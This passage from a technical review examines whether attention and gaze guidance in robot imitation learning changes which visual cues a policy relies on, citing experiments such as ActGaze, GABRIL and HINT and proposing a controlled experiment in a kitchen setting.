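People can correct a robot by pushing its arm, but a push changes many things at once. Moving the arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the edge of the table and lengthen its path. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose replaying the robot's motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, the difference in acceptability must come from the objects that were moved. This is an intervention like those in the game experiments, except that the person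 uses it to express a preference.

The robot learns from a sequence of scenes $s_1,s_2,\dots$ that runs from worst to best. A network assigns each scene a cost $\phi$, and training makes earlier scenes more costly than later ones. A loss with this effect is

$$-\sum_{i<j}\log\frac{e^{\phi(s_i)}}{e^{\phi(s_i)}+e^{\phi(s_j)}} .$$

In one simulated test, the robot had to learn to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. When the sequences showed the arm moving, every model learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, rather than the laptop itself. When the sequences showed the laptop moving, a model that received the gripper's position relative to each object learned a cost function close to the correct one. Models that had to compute such relations themselves learned to avoid too large an area.

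The test shows that moving an object can resolve an ambiguity that moving the arm does not. Ngui and colleagues created the sequences themselves, so the test doesn't show that ordinary users would make useful edits. The researchers plan a user study. The models also received the objects' positions and types directly, so they did not have to find the laptop in a camera image.

### Human effort and improvement

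If the argument for guidance is right, guidance should take less human effort than giving more demonstrations. The clearest comparison comes from RECON. Each demonstration took 16.6 seconds. Guidance took 8.6 seconds in total, 4.6 to place the beacon for two plate positions and 4 to record the play data. Plain imitation needed more than six demonstrations to match what RECON achieved with four, which added at least 33.2 seconds of teaching. Each second of guidance replaced about four seconds of demonstration. This ratio comes from one expert and one simple task, and it excludes the time to set up the beacons and software.

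Saran and colleagues also trained unguided Atari agents on 300 minutes of play. Gaze-guided agents trained on 15 minutes outscored them in 13 of the 20 games, but in eight of those 13, the additional data had made plain imitation worse. In the 12 games where more data helped, the unguided agents scored higher in seven and the guided agents in five. That is still a good result for gaze guidance, since the guided agents had a twentieth of the playing time. Tuning may also have helped the guided agents, because the researchers tried seven weights for the gaze loss.

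Gaze recordings may not need to cover every demonstration. In two Atari games, GABRIL still performed reasonably well when only 20 per cent of the training data included gaze.

Drawing boxes did not slow EXPAND's trainers much. In half an hour, they gave 2,026 labels with boxes, 16 per cent fewer than the 2,405 they gave without them. This was largely because an object detector helped with the boxes, and a cluttered kitchen might need more corrections than a driving game.

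In ViSaRL, marking ten frames per task led to 13 more successes in 40 trials. Liang and colleagues did not compare this with spending the same time on more demonstrations, so the result does not show which is the better use of a teacher's time.

### Guidance without human marks

Several methods are meant to achieve the same results without a person. OREO groups the pixels of a game frame into objects and hides whole objects at random during training, which makes it harder for an agent to depend on any one of them. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' comparison, OREO and GABRIL both scored 13.0 per cent above plain imitation on ordinary Atari frames. When actions were written on the frames, OREO's advantage was 11.3 per cent and GABRIL's was 27.1 per cent, so gaze helped most when there was a known coincidental cue to ignore. Combining the two methods raised the advantage to 29.3 per cent.

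A vision-language model can also replace the person who marks the images. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) uses one to identify and track the key objects in the demonstrations, then uses the resulting saliency maps to guide an imitation learner. This should work well if the instruction names the object that matters, as "pick up the cup" does. The marks may be too coarse for precise work, where the robot needs to see the rim of a hole more than the object around it.

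Zhu and colleagues compared their method, ActGaze, with two methods that use boxes from an object-detection model. One has the policy predict the box before it acts, and the other trains the policy to reconstruct the contents of the box. On two precise insertion tasks with a real robot, the box methods succeeded in 22 and 25 of 40 trials, and ActGaze succeeded in 35. The unmodified policy had succeeded in 73 of 100 trials on the same tasks in a separate session, a higher rate than either box method. The boxes may therefore not have helped, although conditions can differ between sessions.

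ActGaze takes its guidance from the policy itself. It first trains $\pi_{0.5}$ on demonstrations. It then hides whole camera views and blurs small regions, and records how much each change increases the error in the predicted action. A small network learns to predict a "gaze" map $\hat g$ from these results. Finally, the policy trains further with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{action}}+\lambda\,\lVert \alpha-\hat g\rVert^2 ,$$

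where $\alpha$ is the policy's attention to each patch.

Zhu and colleagues used 200 demonstrations for each of four tasks: inserting a straw, inserting a hose, joining LEGO bricks and plugging in a connector. They ran 50 trials per task on a real robot, and the success rate rose from 77.0 to 91.5 per cent. This is one of the largest real-robot tests of attention guidance discussed here, and the method used no human marks in training.

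ActGaze would not repair the bowl policy, however. Blurring the bowl increases that policy's error and blurring the cup does not, so the gaze network would learn to mark the bowl, and the last stage of training would push the policy's attention further towards it. Comparing the predictions with the demonstrated actions doesn't help, because following the bowl gives the right action in every demonstration. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that ActGaze inherits the original policy's biases and that repeating the procedure may not remove them.

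Their robustness tests are consistent with this limit. With extra LEGO pieces around the target, ActGaze succeeded in 15 of 20 trials and the original policy in 13. Under a strong lamp, both succeeded in 11 of 20, down from 19 for ActGaze and 18 for the original policy. ActGaze may improve precision by focusing attention on cues that already help the policy, without making the policy less sensitive to the wrong cues.

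A person can judge which cues the policy should use. General-purpose models can increasingly do this too, but they may miss what matters in a particular task. When Liang and colleagues applied a saliency model trained on ordinary photographs to their robot scenes, it consistently marked the robot arm and missed the drawer handle. A current vision-language model would probably find the handle if the instruction mentioned a drawer. It would have more trouble with an unstated household rule, such as keeping open cups away from the laptop.

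People can provide this knowledge without marking every frame. An engineer could use interventions to list the objects that change the robot's actions, then ask the demonstrator which of them should. For the kitchen policy, the list might contain only the cup and the bowl. The demonstrator could rule out the bowl in a few seconds, and a short recording in which somebody moves the bowl would give the robot images to learn from.

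## Does guidance change what the policy uses, or only its map?

Suppose the engineer trains the kitchen policy with attention guidance, and its saliency map now highlights the cup. If the training rewarded such a map, the map is weak evidence that the policy has stopped relying on the bowl. A higher success rate is better evidence, but guidance can raise it for reasons unrelated to the cup.

GABRIL, the gaze method of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, trains a network's last convolutional layer to be most active where the person looked. Later layers still determine how those activations affect the action. Let $a_c$ and $a_b$ be the activations at the cup and the bowl, and suppose the rest of the network computes

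$$u=0\cdot a_c+10\cdot a_b .$$

If $a_c=0.9$ and $a_b=0.1$, nine tenths of the map's brightness is on the cup, but only the bowl affects the action. Penalties on gradients constrain the output more directly, but the gradients of a classifier's class scores can change while its probabilities stay the same.

Guidance can also improve performance through regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. An extra training term may have this effect even if the marks behind it are meaningless. To test for this effect, researchers have to train some models with meaningless marks, and most studies that do so use image tasks.

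### Meaningless marks that worked as well as human ones

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) studied visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a photograph. Models often guess from the question's wording, such as by answering "yellow" to any question about a banana's colour. Such guesses tend to fail on the dataset VQA-CPv2 because the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing.

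Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 percentage points. Both train a model to have larger gradients on the image regions that people marked as important. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with inverted human marks, which favour the irrelevant regions, and with random marks.

| Marks used in training | HINT: test accuracy | SCR: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
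| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Human, inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn in every training pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between kinds of marks were not statistically significant. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0 per cent to between 69.6 and 75.9 per cent. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the methods work by making the model forget which answers were common. To test this, they replaced the marks with a loss that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this loss to a fixed 1 per cent of the training data gave an accuracy of 48.9 per cent. On a related dataset where the common answers stay the same, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy with every kind of mark.

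The human marks affected the gradients a little. Among correct answers, the most influential region was one of the three most relevant regions 30 per cent of the time with HINT and 20 per cent with SCR. Both figures were higher than with the meaningless marks, but the better maps did not improve accuracy.

This result may not carry over to the kitchen. The coincidental cue in VQA-CPv2 is in the question, so any training that makes the model depend less on the words will help, wherever the marks fall on the photograph. In the kitchen, the cue is the bowl, which is in the image, so it should matter more whether the marks fall on the bowl or the cup.

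### Marks that had to be in the right place

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, tested guidance on a cue inside the image, a small grey square in one corner of images of handwritten digits. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without guidance scored 78.9 per cent on the test images, compared with 98.8 per cent for one trained on digits without squares.

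The researchers compared six methods. Four penalise a network for relying on regions that a user marks as irrelevant. HINT rewards it for relying on relevant regions, and the counterexample method adds copies of the training images with the irrelevant region randomised. The researchers tried both correct and arbitrary marks. For the penalty methods, the arbitrary marks covered a small rectangle that touched neither the digit nor the square. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no guidance.

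| Method | Correct marks | Arbitrary marks |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on gradients | +19.9 | +3.3 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps | +18.5 | −4.2 |
| Penalty on second derivatives | +20.2 | −22.1 |
| CDEP, a penalty on the marked region's contribution | +18.2 | +17.8 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +4.1 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +0.3 |

CDEP improved the network almost as much with arbitrary marks as with correct ones, so little of its gain came from the marks being correct. The other five methods needed correct marks for most or all of their benefit. Because the test breaks the link between shade and digit, their gains are good evidence that the networks stopped relying on the square.

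The conditions were favourable, since the square never overlapped the digit and simulated users marked it exactly. Rewarding attention to the right region was less dependable than penalising attention to the wrong one. HINT, which rewards attention, scored 58.2 per cent on pictures of clothing with the same squares, no better than the unguided network's 58.3, while the gradient penalty reached 89.4. A network can attend to the garment and still use the square, so a robot's attention to a cup doesn't rule out that it is also using the bowl.

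Friedrich and colleagues also measured what share of the square each saliency map marked. For the digits, the gradient penalty reduced this share from 23.1 per cent to zero on gradient maps, but only from 38.7 to 13.3 per cent on Grad-CAM maps. On maps from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image, it fell from 59.8 to 32.1 per cent. The map used in training makes the improvement look more complete than the other maps do. But the other maps may understate it, since this network's accuracy had fully recovered.

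With a penalty on Grad-CAM maps, the maps marked 0.9 per cent of some coloured patches in photographs of skin lesions, down from 35.2 per cent. Test accuracy stayed at 88.4 per cent. The researchers regard the cleaner maps as an improvement in their own right. However, they had removed images with patches from the test set, so the accuracy could not show whether the network still used the patches. Adding a patch to test images and checking whether the prediction changed would have been more informative.

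### Better predictions without better maps

In medical images, the coincidental cue is often harder to outline. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two hospitals. Of the patients with the condition, 90 per cent came from one hospital in the training set and from the other in the test set. In a second task, detecting pneumonia, they reversed the link between the disease and the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

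The guidance consisted of masks around the relevant anatomy. One method trained the network only on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. Another, ActDiff, penalised differences between the network's internal responses to the shuffled image and the full one. GradMask and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues penalised gradients outside the mask. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. It also gives the overlap between gradient maps and masks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

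| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The unguided pneumonia network had an AUC below 0.5 on the reversed test set, which is worse than guessing. ActDiff improved the AUC most, but the network's saliency maps matched the masks slightly less well than they did without guidance. GradMask produced the maps that matched the masks best, but the network performed only at about chance.

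Viviano and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a doubtful way to diagnose poor generalisation. They suggest that the cause may not always be confined to one part of the image. Signs of a particular hospital or viewing direction can appear throughout an X-ray, including the lungs, in which case no mask can separate them from signs of disease. Unfaithful maps could also explain the results, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

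Better maps generally came with better generalisation in an artificial task where the cue was a separate object, a box in the corner of an image of crosses. The bowl is also a separate object, so marks may work well against it. Kitchen lighting is more like the hospital, because it changes how the cup itself looks. Guidance can also do harm when there is no coincidence to remove. When pneumonia had no link to the viewing direction, ActDiff reduced the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60.

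### Evidence from agents and robots

Some studies of agents include partial controls for regularisation. Guan and colleagues' EXPAND method blurs everything outside a trainer's boxes. For comparison, they also blurred or cropped the same frames without using the boxes. This did not help the agents and made some of them worse, so the boxes mattered.

Saran and colleagues replaced gaze heatmaps with maps of movement on the screen for agents that learn from video without recorded actions. The movement maps also improved the agents' scores, though less on average than gaze did. In a separate test of AGIL, an earlier gaze method with extra network layers, they fed those layers the plain image instead of gaze. The agents still beat plain imitation, so some of AGIL's advantage came from its larger network.

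*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) trains the attention of $\pi_0$, a vision-language-action model, to match gaze heatmaps from another network that predicts where people would look. Average success rose from 82.0 to 90.8 per cent on LIBERO and by 8 to 12 percentage points on three real-robot tasks.

These experiments compare guided policies with unguided ones, so they don't show whether the location of the gaze mattered. The unguided policy may also have been undertrained. Fei and colleagues measured a 94.2 per cent success rate for $\pi_0$ on LIBERO without gaze, although their training set-up may have differed. When Pani and Yang changed the lighting, the guided policy's success rate on one group of tasks fell by 6.4 points and the unguided policy's by 8.7. This suggests that the guided policy was slightly more robust to lighting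 changes, but the test did not target a cue that the policy was known to use.

*Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that the content of the signal matters. The researchers recorded where people looked while moving cutlery with their bare hands, a hand-held gripper, a jointed leader arm, or a leader arm that controlled a separate follower robot. For each method, they trained a network to predict gaze. They then trained policies on the same robot demonstrations, but blended a fractal pattern into the parts of each image far from the predicted gaze. The table gives success rates over 16 trials.

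| Source of the gaze | Pick | Place | Pick, extra objects | Place, extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 43.8% | 93.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| Bare hands | 75.0% | 100.0% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hand-held gripper | 75.0% | 31.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Leader arm | 37.5% | 62.5% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| Leader and follower | 0.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% | 18.8% |

Gaze from bare-handed movements helped in every condition, while gaze from the leader and follower made the policy much worse than no gaze at all. If the benefit came only from disturbing part of the image, all four sources should have helped about equally. Some of the difference may come from the gaze predictors, because gaze that moves between several objects is harder to predict. The extra objects also test robustness to clutter; they don't break a particular coincidence that the policy could have relied on.

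### What people look at and what they leave unmarked

People operating the follower robot looked at its gripper more, probably because they could not feel where it was, whereas the robot already gets the gripper's position from its joints. Ishida and colleagues found that asking people to look at the cutlery and its destination shifted their gaze towards those objects. They also cite research showing that a fixation reveals where someone is looking but not what information they are taking in.

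People can also use things they don't look at. Saran and colleagues point out that gaze does not show attention to things in peripheral vision or memory, and argue that unmarked regions may therefore still contain information needed for a decision.

The test with written past actions may overstate how selective gaze is in a kitchen. The players could not have looked at the writing, because it was added later to recordings from an existing dataset. A demonstrator in a kitchen does see the bowl, and may glance at it to avoid knocking it over.

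A robot may have good reason to use something that people leave unmarked. As a gripper descends, its shadow on the counter moves closer to it, so a policy with one camera could use the shadow to judge height. A demonstrator with two eyes has little need for the shadow and might mark it as irrelevant. Strong guidance would then stop the policy from using a helpful cue.

Pani and Yang found that strong guidance can hurt performance. Average success was 90.8 per cent with a gaze weight of 0.001, 82.2 per cent with 0.01 and 41.6 per cent with 10. The policy may have needed information outside the predicted gaze, but a weight as large as 10 could also have overwhelmed the training signal for the actions.

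Errors in the saliency map can also mislead people who give feedback by correcting it. If the bowl policy's map wrongly marks a lamp, the demonstrator will tell the robot to ignore the lamp, and the policy will keep following the bowl. If the map wrongly marks the cup, the demonstrator will see nothing to correct. In an example from Friedrich and colleagues, a Grad-CAM map of their unguided digit network did not mark the grey square, although the network's test accuracy showed that it relied on the squares. A user who saw only that map would have left the fault in place. Asking demonstrators about objects found by intervention, instead of by a map, avoids this problem.

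### An experiment with four kinds of training

To separate the effect of the marks from regularisation, the engineer could train four groups of policies on the same kitchen demonstrations. The first group gets no guidance, the second gets human marks on the cup, and the third gets random marks of the same size. The fourth gets human marks taken from other images, which have a realistic shape and typical position but don't show where the cup is in the current image. The cup's position has to vary widely, or the marks from other images will often land on it by chance.

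The engineer then measures the success rate over whole tasks with the bowl moved out of its usual position beside the cup. The engineer also measures how far the gripper's predicted target moves when only the bowl slides 10 centimetres. The target should move 10 centimetres if the policy relies only on the bowl, and not at all if it relies only on the cup. Finally, the engineer moves only the cup, to check that the policy has not simply become unresponsive.

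The figures below are invented to show two opposite outcomes.

| Marks | Map brightness on the cup, both outcomes | Outcome A: success | Outcome A: target shift | Outcome B: success | Outcome B: target shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 8 cm | 30% | 8 cm |
| Random | 20% | 35% | 8 cm | 45% | 8 cm |
| Human, shuffled | 25% | 40% | 7 cm | 44% | 8 cm |
| Human | 80% | 80% | 1 cm | 45% | 8 cm |

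In outcome A, human marks raise success by 50 percentage points. Random marks account for 5 of these, and the typical shape and position of human marks for another 5. The remaining 40 depend on the marks being on the cup in the right image. The target also nearly stops following the bowl, so guidance has changed what the policy uses.

In outcome B, human and random marks both raise success by 15 points, and the target follows the bowl as closely as before. The policies may have become better at correcting their course once the cup comes into the wrist camera's view. In both outcomes, an engineer who looked only at the human-marked group would see a much better map and a higher success rate.

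A mixed result is also possible. If the target shift fell to 3 centimetres in all three guided groups, the training would have reduced the policy's reliance on the bowl, but nobody would have needed to mark the cup. The group without guidance is essential because random marks can do harm, so human marks might beat them without being any better than no marks.

The comparison is fair only if the engineer tunes the strength of the guidance equally carefully for each kind of mark. Showing that two groups perform about equally also requires many trials. With success rates near 45 per cent, measuring the difference to within 10 percentage points takes about 190 independent trials per group, preferably spread over several training runs.

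Several studies already include parts of this experiment. All the studies in the table compare guidance with no guidance.

| Study | Control for the content of the signal | Test with a known coincidental cue |
|---|---|---|
| Ishida and colleagues, real robot | gaze from four devices | no, only extra objects |
| Pani and Yang, simulated and real robots | only the strength of guidance varies | no |
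| Guan and colleagues, games | blurring and cropping without the boxes | no |
| Saran and colleagues, games | maps of movement | written past actions, without the movement control |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues, games | OREO, which uses no gaze | written past actions |

The real-robot test of RECON also had guided and unguided groups. Pani and Yang's simulated tasks may be the easiest to extend. A network generates their gaze heatmaps, so researchers could shuffle them between images without recording anyone's gaze. A simulator can also move one object without changing the rest of the scene.
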